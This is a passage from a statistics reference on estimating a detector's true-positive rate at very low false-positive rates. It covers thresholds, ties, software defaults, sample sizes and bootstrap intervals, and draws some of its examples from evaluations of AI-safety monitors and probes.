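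Leaving a margin for sampling error in the threshold lowers the TPR. The next table shows by how much for the same pair of distributions, at a target FPR of 0.1% with 95% confidence. The last column is the TPR at the mean true FPR.

| Negatives | False positives allowed | Mean true FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | 0 | 0.033% | 8.0% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 0.050% | 9.8% |
| 100,000 | 83 | 0.084% | 12.7% |
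| Unlimited | – | 0.1% | 13.8% |

A guaranteed threshold suits an operator who has promised to keep false alarms below a limit. It is less suited to describing how good a detector is, because it makes the same detector look worse on a smaller test set. To describe the detector, an evaluator with 10,000 negatives could allow 9 false positives, which makes the mean true FPR almost exactly 0.1%, and report the range of the true FPR alongside the TPR.

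Tong and colleagues also propose a version of the ROC plot that shows the effect of limited data. Its horizontal axis is the upper confidence bound on the FPR instead of the measured FPR, and each threshold appears as a vertical line between the lower and upper bounds on the TPR. With 200 negatives and 95% confidence, the leftmost line would be at 1.5%, so the plot would have no line at 0.1%. The bounds are valid for one threshold at a time, so the stated confidence doesn't hold if an evaluator picks the best-looking point on the plot.

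The same method can limit missed detections instead of false alarms. Tong and colleagues applied it this way to forecasts of state-led mass killings, using 6,365 observations, only 60 of which preceded a mass killing. If 30 of those 60 are held out, the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee with 90% confidence is 7.4%. They suggest that 20% might be a reasonable limit if users can accept false alarms on up to 40% of the other observations.

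Many data sets are too small for even a loose guarantee. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, cite a widely used lung cancer data set with 181 patients, of whom 31 have the cancer type that a doctor would least want to misclassify. Limiting that error to 5% with 95% confidence requires at least 59 held-out cases of that type, nearly twice as many as the data set contains. Their alternative method has no such minimum because it assumes that the measurements in each class are normally distributed. At 0.1%, such a method would depend on the normal distribution fitting the far tail, where a small sample has almost no data to check the fit.

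### Ties, interpolation and software defaults

Two evaluators using the same scores can report different TPRs at 0.1% FPR, because the measured FPR rarely equals the target and they may handle the mismatch differently. The most common rule, "at most", takes the highest TPR among thresholds whose measured FPR does not exceed the target. *DIME* (Do and Alabi, 2026), a paper on membership inference, defines TPR at 1% FPR this way. Another rule uses the threshold whose measured FPR is closest to the target. A third interpolates linearly between neighbouring points on the ROC curve to estimate the TPR at the target.

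The table below compares these rules on two examples. The first is the data set of five positives and five negatives from the start of this reference, with a target FPR of 15%. Its best TPR is 20% at an FPR of zero and 80% at an FPR of 20%. In the second, a language model rates texts 0, 1 or 2, and the target FPR is 0.1%. The model gives the top rating to 60 of 100 positives and 3 of 2,000 negatives, so its lowest nonzero FPR is 0.15%.

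| Rule | TPR for the ten examples, target 15% | TPR for the rated texts, target 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| At most the target | 20% | 0% |
| Straight line between points | 65% | 40% |
| Closest to the target | 80% | 60% |

An operator could achieve the interpolated figure of 40% by flagging a random two-thirds of the texts with the top rating, but few would want to, since texts with identical ratings would then be treated differently. Interpolation is harder to defend for the ten examples. No two scores are tied, so the full ROC curve consists only of horizontal and vertical steps, and its TPR at an FPR of 15% is 20%, the same as under the "at most" rule. The 65% arises only if the code keeps the best TPR at each FPR and connects those points with sloping lines.

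The "closest" rule can give a measured FPR almost twice the target. With 501 to 999 negatives and a target of 0.1%, it allows one false positive, where the "at most" rule allows none. At 501 negatives, one false positive is an FPR of about 0.2%.

Common software packages differ in their defaults:

- TorchMetrics' *Sensitivity At Specificity* uses the "at most" rule. It returns the highest TPR for a given minimum specificity, which is 1 minus the FPR.
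- TensorFlow has a metric with the same rule, but by default it tries only 200 thresholds, spread evenly from 0 to 1. If a detector gives its top negatives and all its positives scores between 0.995 and 1, the metric has no threshold that separates them and can report a TPR of zero for a perfect ranking.
- The R package pROC interpolates if the requested FPR is not on the curve. According to its manual page, *Coordinates of a ROC curve*, it then returns a missing value for the threshold, because no threshold in the data produces that point.
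- MATLAB's perfcurve function returns the closest FPR in the data by default. It turns this setting off when it computes confidence bounds by bootstrap or cross-validation, so asking for an interval can change the estimate itself.
- scikit-learn's *roc_curve* returns the points of the curve and leaves the choice of rule to the user.

The scikit-learn function flags scores equal to the threshold as well as those above it, so a threshold equal to the (k+1)th highest negative score gives k + 1 false positives instead of k. By default, the function also omits points that lie on a straight line between their neighbours. Without ties, this does not affect the TPR under the "at most" rule, but it can affect the threshold. If the TPR stays the same from 6 to 14 false positives and the target allows 10, the user gets the threshold with 6. An evaluator who wants to deploy the threshold should turn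 this option off.

Dugan and colleagues adjust the threshold until the measured FPR is within 0.05 percentage points of the target. After 50 failed attempts, they use the closest FPR below the target. With 200 human texts and a target of 0.1%, every attempt would fail, leaving an FPR of zero. Every threshold above the highest-scoring human text has an FPR of zero, but these thresholds can have very different TPRs.

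Ties cause further trouble in code that sorts the examples and processes them one at a time. According to the help text for Octave's roc function, results can depend on the order of the examples if scores repeat. For the rated texts above, if the code lists positives first among the top-rated texts, it would find a TPR of 60% with no false positives. If it lists negatives first, the TPR is zero until it has counted all three false positives. A user's own code had this flaw in a MATLAB forum thread, *KNN classifier with ROC Analysis*. The classifier compared each example with its three nearest neighbours, so it had at most four distinct scores and its ROC curve could have no more than four points.

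The Neyman-Pearson algorithm's guarantee holds when scores are tied, as long as the detector flags only scores strictly above the threshold. Leaving scores equal to the threshold unflagged can only make the true FPR lower than the formula assumes. The guarantee does not apply if the detector also flags those scores. The "at most" rule with strict inequality is therefore the safest convention. Publishing k, n0 and the threshold along with the TPR lets readers work out the uncertainty.

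### Separate calibration and test sets

The negatives used to set the threshold must be different from those used to train the detector. Training lowers the scores of the negatives it uses, so a threshold based on them would be too low for new negatives. The Neyman-Pearson algorithm therefore holds back half of the negatives by default, though Tong, Xia and colleagues found that choosing the proportion from the data lowers the false-negative rate.

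It is less clear whether to hold back a further set of negatives for testing. The main benefit is that the evaluator can use the calibration negatives freely to choose the detector and its threshold. Without a test set, the beta distribution applies only if the evaluator fixed k beforehand and did not use those negatives to choose the detector. A researcher who compares probes on 30 layers of a model and keeps the one with the highest TPR at zero false positives violates the second condition, and the selected probe is likely to be one whose threshold was too low by luck. On a fresh test set, the number of false positives is binomial regardless of how the researcher chose the probe and threshold, so the exact interval applies. A test set collected where the detector will run can also reveal that the negatives there differ from those in the calibration set.

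Splitting the negatives into a calibration set and a test set leaves fewer in each. Suppose an evaluator has a finished detector and 3,000 negatives. Setting the threshold on all of them, with no false positives allowed, guarantees an FPR of at most 0.1% with 95% confidence. If the evaluator instead sets the threshold on 1,500 and tests it on the other 1,500, a test with no false positives only shows, at the same confidence, that the FPR is below 0.2%. It is therefore better to use all the negatives for calibration when the detector and the number of allowed false positives are fixed in advance, but a separate test set is necessary if either depends on the data.

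Evaluators who split their negatives into calibration and test sets should expect the two measured FPRs to differ. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques F., 2023) derives the exact distribution of the error rate on a finite batch of new examples, which depends only on the target rate and the sizes of the calibration set and the batch. If an evaluator sets the threshold at the highest of 1,000 negative scores and tests it on another 1,000, the highest score of all 2,000 is equally likely to be in either set, so there is a 50% chance of at least one false positive in the test. The chance of three or more is about one in eight, since the three highest scores would all have to be in the test set. A test FPR of 0.3% after a calibration FPR of zero is therefore weak evidence that the two sets come from different populations.

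Positives do not need to be split in the same way. If the positives and negatives are independent samples, a threshold that depends only on negatives can be treated as fixed when estimating the TPR, even if those negatives are in the same test set. The intervals for a fixed threshold therefore apply, and all positives that were not used to train or choose the detector can go into the test set.

An evaluator can combine a lower bound on the TPR with the guarantee on the FPR. For joint confidence of 95%, each bound again needs 97.5% confidence. At a target FPR of 0.1%, this raises the minimum number of negatives from 2,995 to 3,688 and lowers the number of false positives allowed in 10,000 negatives from 4 to 3.

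## Planning how many positives and negatives to collect

Before seeing any scores, an evaluator has to decide how many positives and negatives to collect. For estimating the TPR at a target FPR, the evaluator can use a formula from medical statistics that combines the error from having few positives with the error from a misplaced threshold, and can see which is larger. An operator who needs a guaranteed threshold also has to meet the minimum numbers of negatives given in the previous section.

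### The variance of the estimated TPR

The evaluator uses n0 negatives to set the threshold for a target FPR of a, then reports the share of n1 positives above it. Even if the threshold were placed perfectly, that share would have binomial variance R(1 − R)/n1, where R is the true TPR at the target FPR.

The threshold's true FPR also varies around the target, with a variance of about a(1 − a)/n0. Let s be the slope of the ROC curve at a. If the true FPR is too high by a small amount d, the TPR is too high by about s × d, so the misplaced threshold adds a variance of s² × a(1 − a)/n0. The positives and negatives are separate samples, so the two errors are independent and their variances add up:

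variance ≈ R(1 − R)/n1 + s² × a(1 − a)/n0.

The square root is the standard error of the TPR, and 1.96 standard errors are the half-width of a 95% interval.

Zhou and Qin (2003), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Sensitivity at a Fixed Level of Specificity*, reach the same formula by working from the variance of the estimated threshold. Let f0 and f1 be the densities of negative and positive scores at the threshold. The estimated threshold has a variance of about a(1 − a)/(n0 f0²), and moving it changes the TPR at the rate f1. Multiplying the variance by f1² gives the threshold term above, because s = f1/f0.

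In 1950, Samuel Greenhouse and Nathan Mantel studied how to evaluate diagnostic tests at a fixed error rate. In 1987, Kristian Linnet proposed adding the two variances and showed that intervals that ignore the threshold error can cover the true value far less often than they should. Zhou and Qin wrote out the general formula, which Linnet had not stated explicitly. *Nonparametric and semiparametric estimation of the receiver operating characteristic curve* (Hsieh and Turnbull, 1996) developed large-sample theory for estimated ROC curves. In *Confidence Bands for ROC Curves* (2004), Macskassy and Provost complained that much of the medical work on uncertainty in these curves had not reached machine learning.

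### Why the slope is steep at low false-positive rates

Lowering the threshold slightly flags more positives in proportion to f1, the density of positive scores at the threshold, and more negatives in proportion to f0, the density of negative scores there. At a very low FPR, the threshold is in the upper tail of the negative scores, where f0 is tiny. If the detector is reasonably good, many positives score in the same region, so f1 is much larger than f0 and the ROC curve is steep.

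Operators looking for rare cases usually have to work on the steep part of the ROC curve. In a medical screening example in the National Academies' *Appendix D*, a false positive does a tenth as much harm as a true positive does good. If 10% of the population has the disease, the best threshold is where the slope is (0.9 × 0.05)/(0.1 × 0.5), or 0.90. At a prevalence of 1%, the same calculation gives a slope of 9.9. It gives a slope of about 100 for a monitor looking for one case in 10,000 if its operator would accept up to 100 more false alarms to catch one more case.

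### A worked example

Suppose both classes have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, and the means are 0 for negatives and 3 for positives. The AUROC is 0.983. The threshold for a 0.1% FPR is 3.09, and the TPR there is 46%. The density at that threshold is 0.397 for positives and 0.00337 for negatives, so the slope of the ROC curve is about 118.

The table gives standard errors for a test with 200 positives, in percentage points of TPR.

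| Target FPR | Negatives | Expected false positives | Error from positives | Error from threshold | Total standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 11.8 | 12.3 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 100 | 3.5 | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 4.8 |

With 1,000 negatives, the 95% interval at a 0.1% FPR is about 24 points wide on each side. The same negatives are enough for a standard error below 5 points at a 1% FPR. To see why, rewrite the threshold error for small a as

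s × a / √(expected number of false positives).

In this example, s × a is nearly the same at a 0.1% FPR (0.118) as at 1% (0.119), so the stricter target is harder to measure only because a tenth as many negatives score above the threshold.

The quantity s × a is also easier to estimate than the slope. It is the rise in TPR per unit of the natural logarithm of the FPR, so an evaluator can read it off an ROC curve with a logarithmic FPR axis. In the example, the TPR rises from 38.6% at an FPR of 0.05% to 54.8% at 0.2%. Dividing the rise by ln 4 gives 0.117, close to the true value.

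Real detectors can have much steeper curves. The AgentDecept probe's measured TPR rose by 38 points between FPRs of 1% and 2%, so s × a is about 0.55. If that estimate is right and the negatives are independent, even a test with 10 expected false positives would have a threshold error of about 17 points.

### Dividing a labelling budget

In the worked example, with 200 positives and a 0.1% FPR, the positives and negatives contribute equal standard errors at about 11,000 negatives, or 56 per positive. The total standard error is then 5.0 points. Doubling either the negatives or the positives would reduce it to 4.3, but doubling the positives takes 200 new examples instead of 11,000. Adding negatives alone could not reduce it below 3.5 points, because that much error comes from having only 200 positives.

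Many evaluations use equal numbers of positives and negatives. Janes and Pepe, in *The optimal ratio of cases to controls for estimating the classification accuracy*, point out that this can be the best design for studies of association, but that measuring how well a test classifies people is a different problem. For a fixed total number of examples, their formula for the best number of negatives per positive is

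n0/n1 = s × √(a(1 − a) / (R(1 − R))).

This gives 7.5 in the worked example. The next table shows the standard error for different ways of dividing 10,000 examples.

| Positives | Negatives | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9,900 | 6.2 |
| 500 | 9,500 | 4.4 |
| 1,179 | 8,821 | 4.2 |
| 2,500 | 7,500 | 4.4 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 5.3 |

The error changes little near the best split, so a rough estimate of the best ratio of negatives to positives is enough. If a positive costs c times as much as a negative, that ratio rises by a factor of √c. At 20 times the cost, it would be about 33 negatives per positive.

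A data set designed to measure AUROC may have the wrong balance of positives and negatives for measuring TPR at a low FPR. *Optimal sampling ratios in comparative diagnostic trials* (Dong, Tang and Rosenberger, 2012) calculates that equal numbers of each are close to ideal for comparing two AUROCs when scores are normally distributed. With exponentially distributed scores, the best design has about 1.5 positives per negative.

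Software defaults can also give the wrong ratio. Izmirlian's *cc.ROC* documents an R function that computes the best ratio and assumes a slope of 1 unless the user supplies another value. With a slope of 1, the formula above would give 16 positives per negative in the worked example, when the right answer is 7.5 negatives per positive.

### Planning before the slope is known

The slope depends on the score distributions, which the evaluator may not know when planning the test. Dong and colleagues warn that assuming the wrong distribution can make a study too small. If a detector had exponentially distributed scores and the same 46% TPR at a 0.1% FPR as the worked example, its slope would be 52 instead of 118. The test would then need less than a fifth as many negatives for the same threshold error, and the best ratio would be 3.3 negatives per positive.

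Their solution is to collect the data in two stages. The evaluator starts with an assumed ratio, re-estimates it from the first batch, and adjusts the numbers in the second. They prove that, in large samples, this does not make the final comparison more likely to find a difference where none exists. Their example is a study of blood tests in 135 cancer patients and 218 controls. Data from 60 patients in each group suggested that the best ratio for comparing two AUROCs was 1.53 cancer patients per control. Using that ratio with the same total would have raised the chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in AUROC from 43.8% to 50.9%. Alternatively, the study could have kept the 43.8% chance with 61 fewer patients.

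A first stage of 60 negatives would provide almost no information about the slope at a 0.1% FPR. An evaluator could use the value of s × a measured at a 1% FPR instead, but the two values are not always as close as in the worked example. If the means were 2 apart instead of 3, s × a would be 0.14 at a 1% FPR and 0.065 at 0.1%. A plan based on the value at 1% would then call for more negatives than necessary. Calculating sample sizes for several plausible values of s × a is safer.

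The variance formula also becomes unreliable when the evaluator expects only a few false positives, because it treats the ROC curve as a straight line over the likely range of the true FPR, and that range is wide in small samples. The table below compares the formula's 95% range for the TPR with the range from the beta distribution of the true FPR. It uses the worked example with unlimited positives and a threshold set by the "at most" rule for a 0.1% FPR.

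| Negatives | Expected false positives | Range from the formula | Range from the beta distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.2 | −5% to 98% | 25% to 82% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 23% to 70% | 31% to 68% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 39% to 54% | 40% to 54% |

The formula also ignores which negative score sets the threshold. With 1,000 negatives, the median TPR is 53% if the threshold is the second-highest negative score and 42% if it is the highest. In this example, the formula is accurate enough for planning when 10 or more false positives are expected. With only one or two, it shows that the test is too small but does not give a usable interval.

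### Sample sizes for one detector

If the threshold is fixed in advance, the normal approximation for a 95% interval with half-width h gives n1 = 1.96² × R(1 − R)/h². The required numbers of positives are:

| True TPR | Half-width of 10 points | 5 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97 | 385 | 1,068 |
| 20% or 80% | 62 | 246 | 683 |
| 10% or 90% | 35 | 139 | 385 |

An evaluator who can't estimate the TPR in advance should use the row for 50%, which has the largest numbers. The Clopper-Pearson interval needs about 10, 20 and 33 more positives for the three half-widths. The smallest numbers in the table are also too low because intervals for high or low rates are lopsided. If a detector catches 31 of 35 positives, or 89%, the exact interval is 73% to 97%, which extends 15 points below the estimate.

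A test to show that the TPR exceeds some minimum needs more positives than a half-width calculation suggests. Suppose the true TPR is 50% and a developer wants to show that it is above 40%. With 97 positives, the lower end of a 95% interval has only about an even chance of exceeding 40%. The developer needs about 160 positives for an 80% chance that a one-sided 95% lower bound exceeds 40%.

The number of negatives determines how precisely the evaluator knows the FPR. The next table gives the number needed for a 95% interval whose half-width is a given percentage of the FPR. The last column gives the corresponding half-width for the TPR in the worked example from threshold error alone.

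| Relative half-width for FPR | Negatives at 1% FPR | Negatives at 0.1% FPR | Resulting half-width for TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,500 | 15,400 | 5.9 points |
| 30% | 4,200 | 42,600 | 3.5 points |
| 20% | 9,500 | 95,900 | 2.4 points |
| 10% | 38,000 | 384,000 | 1.2 points |

The table lists designs for measuring the TPR at a 0.1% FPR in the worked example, taking both errors into account. The design in the middle column uses the fewest examples in total. The design in the right-hand column makes the two errors equal, and is the cheapest if a positive costs 56 times as much to collect as a negative.

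| Half-width for TPR | If both classes cost the same | If positives cost 56 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 810 positives, 6,060 negatives | 192 positives, 10,700 negatives |
| 5 points | 3,240 positives, 24,200 negatives | 765 positives, 42,700 negatives |
| 3 points | 9,000 positives, 67,300 negatives | 2,120 positives, 119,000 negatives |

Cutting the half-width from 10 points to 5 takes four times as many examples of each class. These numbers are for a single detector, but comparing two detectors on the same examples requires a separate calculation.

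### The rule of 30

People who test fingerprint readers and voice recognition systems use a simpler planning method, the "rule of 30", which they usually credit to the speech researcher George Doddington. If a test produces at least 30 errors, the tester can be 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the observed one. A tester needs 30,000 negatives to expect 30 false positives at an FPR of 0.1%, and 300 positives to expect 30 missed detections at a TPR of 90%.

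The rule follows from the binomial distribution. When errors are rare, an error rate estimated from k errors has a standard error of about 1/√k of the rate. With k = 30 this is 18%, so a 90% confidence interval extends 30% on each side (1.645 × 18%), and the more common 95% interval would extend 36%. In the worked example, with 30 expected false positives, uncertainty in the threshold would contribute a standard error of 2.2 points, which is smaller than the error from 200 positives.

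The exact 90% confidence interval for 30 false positives in 30,000 negatives is 0.072% to 0.136%, so it extends 36% above the observed rate but only 28% below it. A tester can't choose the number of false positives in advance. If the true FPR is 0.1%, 95% of test sets with 30,000 negatives will contain between 20 and 41 false positives.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent, which is often false in biometrics. Comparing the fingerprints of 250 people in every possible pair gives more than 31,000 comparisons, but one person with unusual prints would affect 249 of them. Tests of language model monitors have the same problem if they count each turn of a conversation as a separate negative. Suppose 30,000 turns come from 3,000 conversations of ten turns each, and false positives within a conversation have a correlation of 0.1. The test set would then be equivalent to only about 16,000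 independent negatives (30,000/(1 + 9 × 0.1)).

### Finding enough positives

When the property is rare, positives can be harder to collect than negatives. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* when they tested "scanners", language models that read transcripts of AI agents taking a benchmark and look for flaws, such as a correct answer left where the agent can find it. A scanner flags a transcript by rating it 2 or higher on a scale from 0 to 3, and human reviewers decide which flaws are real.

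Mohl and colleagues recommend about 100 verified positives for estimating a scanner's TPR. By their calculation, this gives a margin of 10 points if the true TPR is 50% and 8.5 points if it is 85%. The normal approximation would give 7.0 points at 85%. The 8.5-point margin matches the distance from 85% to the lower end of the Clopper-Pearson interval for 85 detections in 100 positives, which is 76.5% to 91.4%.

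That target is reasonable for a rough estimate at a fixed threshold. Mohl and colleagues did not have to estimate a threshold for a strict FPR, and the individual scanners' FPRs on the test set ranged from 3% to 16%. For the detector in the worked example, 100 positives would give a half-width of 9.8 points at a fixed threshold. Having to estimate the threshold for a 0.1% FPR would increase the half-width to 12 points with 10,000 negatives and 25 points with 1,000.

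If 10% of transcripts contain a flaw, an evaluator has to review about 1,000 randomly sampled transcripts to find 100 positives. This also yields about 900 negatives, which is too few to set a threshold at a 0.1% FPR. If only 1% contain a flaw, finding 100 positives takes about 10,000 transcripts, but the evaluator also gets about 9,900 negatives. Most of the error in the worked example would then come from having too few positives.

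To find positives faster, Mohl and colleagues aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark. They still had fewer than 100 verified positives for each type of flaw, with counts ranging from 10 to 62. With 10 positives for failures of the agent's tools, the 95% interval for one scanner's TPR ran from 42% to 100%.

Searching for positives among flagged transcripts also makes a scanner look better than it is, because the scanner has already caught those cases. Mohl and colleagues corrected for this by weighting each reviewed transcript by the number of transcripts it represented. One scanner had flagged 14 of the 20 verified cases of ambiguous answer formats, or 70%, but its estimated TPR after weighting was 25%, with an interval of 13% to 51%. The estimate fell so far because each of the six missed cases represented many unflagged transcripts that nobody had reviewed.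 An evaluator who uses a detector to find its own test positives should therefore plan to review many unflagged examples too, and should not rely on the table for simple random samples.

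## Bootstrap intervals for the true-positive rate and where they fail

An exact binomial interval for the TPR leaves out the uncertainty about where the threshold for a 0.1% FPR lies, and the variance formula in the previous section needs the slope of the ROC curve. Many evaluators use the bootstrap instead, because it needs only the scores:

1. Draw n1 positives at random, with replacement, from the n1 observed positives.
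2. Draw n0 negatives in the same way from the n0 observed negatives.
3. Set the threshold on the resampled negatives, using the same rule as on the original data.
4. Record the share of resampled positives above that threshold.
5. Repeat thousands of times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the recorded TPRs as the limits of a 95% interval.

Stratified resampling draws from each class separately, which keeps the class sizes constant. If the evaluator drew from a single pool instead, some resamples of a small data set might contain no positives.

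In the ten-example data set from the start of this reference, the highest-scoring negative has a score of 9, and the TPR at an FPR of zero is 20%. A resample of five negatives omits that example with probability (4/5)^5, or 33%. The threshold then drops from 9 to 5 or lower, and at least four of the five original positives are above it. The bootstrap interval for the TPR runs from 0% to 100%.

### Resetting the threshold or keeping it fixed

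An evaluator can also skip steps 2 and 3, keep the original threshold and resample only the positives. This estimates how often a monitor with that threshold would catch a positive. The number of detections in a resample then follows a binomial distribution with the observed TPR, so a Wilson or exact interval is a better way to estimate the same uncertainty.

Karne (2026) had good reason to keep thresholds fixed in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*. Each monitor's threshold flagged 100 of 10,000 harmless prompts (1%), so its true FPR is very likely between 0.8% and 1.2% if the prompts are independent.

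The evaluator needs to reset the threshold to find the TPR at an FPR of exactly 1% or 0.1%, for instance to compare it with a published figure. Resetting it can make a large difference if there are few negatives. In *LaRA*, Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026) tried to detect whether a mathematics problem had been in a model's reinforcement learning data by measuring how the model's activations change when parts of the problem are removed or reworded. For each model, the test set had 30 problems from the training data and 30 from a 2026 competition.

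For one model, intervals were computed from 10,000 stratified resamples, with the threshold reset in each. One score, which combines LaRA with an earlier method, Self-Critique, had a true-positive rate of 0.231 at a 5% false-positive rate after two further epochs of training. Its 95% interval ran from 0.000 to 0.920.

The rate 0.231 is 6/26. The rates for LaRA alone in the same table are also multiples of 1/26, while those for Self-Critique are multiples of 1/30, which suggests that four positives had no LaRA score. For 6 detections in 26 positives, the exact interval at a fixed threshold is 9% to 44%. Most of the extra width of the bootstrap interval comes from variation in the threshold. With 30 negatives, a 5% target allows one false positive, and the true FPR of the resulting threshold could be from 0.8% to 17%.

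Gwak and colleagues warn that small differences in TPR at this sample size are not statistically meaningful. Their main results table gives a TPR of 0.38 for what appears to be the same score and checkpoint, so the point estimate is also in doubt. For another model, they report a TPR up to 3.5 times that of the best earlier method, but they computed no intervals for that model.

### Percentile, basic and BCa intervals

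The five steps above produce a percentile interval. Two other common bootstrap intervals use the same resamples but calculate the limits differently. In the formulas for these intervals, T is the TPR measured on the original data, and q(p) is the value below which a fraction p of the resampled TPRs lie.

- The percentile interval runs from q(0.025) to q(0.975).
- The basic interval runs from 2T − q(0.975) to 2T − q(0.025). It assumes that the original estimate differs from the true TPR in the same way that the resampled TPRs differ from the original estimate. If the resampled TPRs are mostly too high, the basic interval extends downwards.
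- The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) interval takes percentiles other than 2.5 and 97.5. It replaces each level p with Φ(z0 + (z0 + zp)/(1 − a(z0 + zp))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and zp is −1.96 or 1.96. The bias constant z0 depends on the share of resampled TPRs that do not exceed T. The acceleration constant a depends on how T changes when the evaluator leaves out one example at a time.

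A basic interval can include impossible values. For the combined score in the LaRA experiment, it would run from −46% to 46%.

Software packages use different versions of the bootstrap interval. The R package pROC has a function for the TPR at a fixed FPR, which returns a percentile interval from 2,000 stratified resamples, according to *Compute the confidence interval of sensitivities at given specificities*. The middle value in its output is the median of the resampled TPRs, which may differ from the TPR on the original data. By default, the function covers FPRs in steps of 10 percentage points, so the user has to request 0.1%. The bootstrap function in the Python library SciPy uses BCa by default.

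### Why the bootstrap fails at the highest scores

The bootstrap treats the observed sample as the population. This works poorly in the upper tail, where the population contains scores that the sample lacks. Drawing 10,000 resamples instead of 2,000 does not help, because the threshold still cannot exceed the highest score among the observed negatives.

A resample of n0 negatives omits any particular one with probability (1 − 1/n0)^n0, which is close to 1/e, or 37%. The highest-scoring negative is therefore in only about 63% of resamples. In the others, the threshold for an FPR of zero is lower than in the original data. The threshold is never higher in any resample, so apart from variation due to the positives, the resampled TPRs are at or above the original TPR.

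The detector from the worked example in the previous section has a true TPR of 46% at a 0.1% FPR. In a typical sample of 200 negatives, the four highest scores are around 2.7, 2.4, 2.2 and 2.1. With so few negatives, the highest score sets the threshold. The table shows how often each of these scores sets the threshold in a resample, and the TPR at that threshold with unlimited positives.

| Highest negative in the resample | Share of resamples | TPR |
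|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 63% | 62% |
| 2.4 | 23% | 73% |
| 2.2 | 9% | 79% |
| 2.1 | 3% | 82% |
| Lower | 2% | Above 82% |

The 95% percentile interval is 62% to 82%. The true value of 46% is well below the interval, and the lower limit equals the original estimate.

This happens in most samples of this size. With unlimited positives, the interval always runs from the TPR at the highest negative to the TPR at the fourth-highest. It contains the true TPR at a 0.1% FPR only if the correct threshold lies between those two scores. As calculated earlier, all 200 negatives are below the correct threshold in 82% of samples, so the coverage is only 18%. The same reasoning gives the coverage for larger samples, and the answer does not depend on how the scores are distributed:

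| Negatives | Negative that sets the threshold | Negatives that set the interval's limits | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Highest | Highest and 4th-highest | 18% |
| 1,000 | 2nd-highest | Highest and 6th-highest | 63% |
| 10,000 | 11th-highest | 6th- and 19th-highest | 93% |

Coverage depends almost entirely on the expected number of false positives. It is about the same with 200 negatives at a 5% FPR as with 10,000 at 0.1%, because both give 10 expected false positives. When there are few positive examples, their random variation widens the interval and can raise its coverage, but the resampled thresholds are just as inaccurate.

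The BCa interval has the same limitation, because its limits are also percentiles of the resampled TPRs. In the example with 200 negatives and unlimited positives, it cannot extend below the original estimate. Its two constants, z0 and *a*, are not much use in that example either. The original estimate is tied with 63% of the resampled TPRs, so z0 depends on how the software counts ties. Leaving out one negative changes the threshold only if that negative is the highest, so *a* is approximately −1/6 regardless of the scores.

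In the example, the basic interval would be 42% to 62%, which contains the true TPR of 46%. But its upper limit is the original estimate, so it misses the true TPR whenever the highest negative is above the correct threshold. This happens in 18% of samples, so the interval's coverage cannot exceed 82%.

Peter Bickel and David Freedman described the problem in *Some Asymptotic Theory for the Bootstrap* (1981). They used the highest observation in a sample to estimate the unknown upper end of a uniform distribution. In large samples, the gap between the estimate and the upper end follows a smooth distribution, but the bootstrap version of that gap is exactly zero 63% of the time, however large the sample is. They also proved that the bootstrap works for quantiles such as the median. The threshold for a 0.1% FPR is also a quantile, which is why coverage approaches 95% with enough negatives.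 The threshold requires many more negatives than the median does because few of them lie near it.

### Alternatives for the rate at a fixed false-positive rate

One remedy is to smooth the scores by adding a small random amount to each resampled score, which allows thresholds above the highest observed negative. The amount of noise, called the bandwidth, determines how far above they can go. A common rule of thumb sets it at 1.06 × (standard deviation) × n^(−1/5), or 0.37 for the 200 negatives in the example. Noise of that size spreads out the negatives enough to raise the threshold for a 0.1% FPR from 3.09 to about 3.29, where the TPR is 39% instead of the true 46%. Smoothing can thus turn an overestimate into an underestimate, and 200 negatives provide little information about the right bandwidth for the far tail.

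Another remedy is to draw fewer negatives in each resample than the data contain. If the evaluator draws 20 from 200, the highest-scoring negative appears in only 10% of resamples, so its score no longer dominates the results. In theory, this fixes the bootstrap for extremes, provided that the resample size grows with the sample size but much more slowly. However, the highest score among 20 negatives is a far lower threshold than the highest among 200, with a mean true FPR of 4.8% instead of 0.5%. The evaluator therefore has to rescale the results to the full sample size, which requires an assumption about the shape of the tail.

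Medical statisticians have developed bootstrap methods for this problem. Platt, Hanley and Yang (2000), in *Bootstrap confidence intervals for the sensitivity of a quantitative diagnostic test*, recommended the BCa interval over earlier approximations. Zhou and Qin proposed two alternatives, which add about two detected and two missed positives to each resample before calculating the TPR. The intervals then use the standard deviation of the resampled TPRs instead of their percentiles. In their simulations, both intervals were shorter than BCa and had more accurate coverage. They considered FPRs such as 5%, 10% and 20%, where even a moderate number of negatives produces several false positives. At much lower FPRs, the threshold can depend on only one or two negatives, and adding positives doesn't correct for that.

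An evaluator with enough negatives can avoid the bootstrap. With 10,000 negatives and a target FPR of 0.1%, the number of negatives above the correct threshold is binomial with a mean of 10, and it is between 4 and 18 with a probability of 98.2%. When the number is in that range, the correct threshold lies between the 19th-highest and the 4th-highest negative. The evaluator takes a lower exact bound on the TPR at the 4th-highest negative and an upper exact bound at the 19th-highest, each with 98.75% confidence. The chance that the threshold range or either bound is wrong is below 5%.

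For the detector in the example, with 200 positives, this typically gives an interval from about 29% to 62%. The variance formula gives 36% to 56%, so guaranteed coverage makes the interval more than one and a half times as wide. With fewer than about 4,400 negatives, there is more than a 1.25% chance that none of them scores above the correct threshold. The lower limit for the TPR is then zero, which is correct because the data are consistent with a threshold far above every negative in the sample.

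### Zero-width intervals

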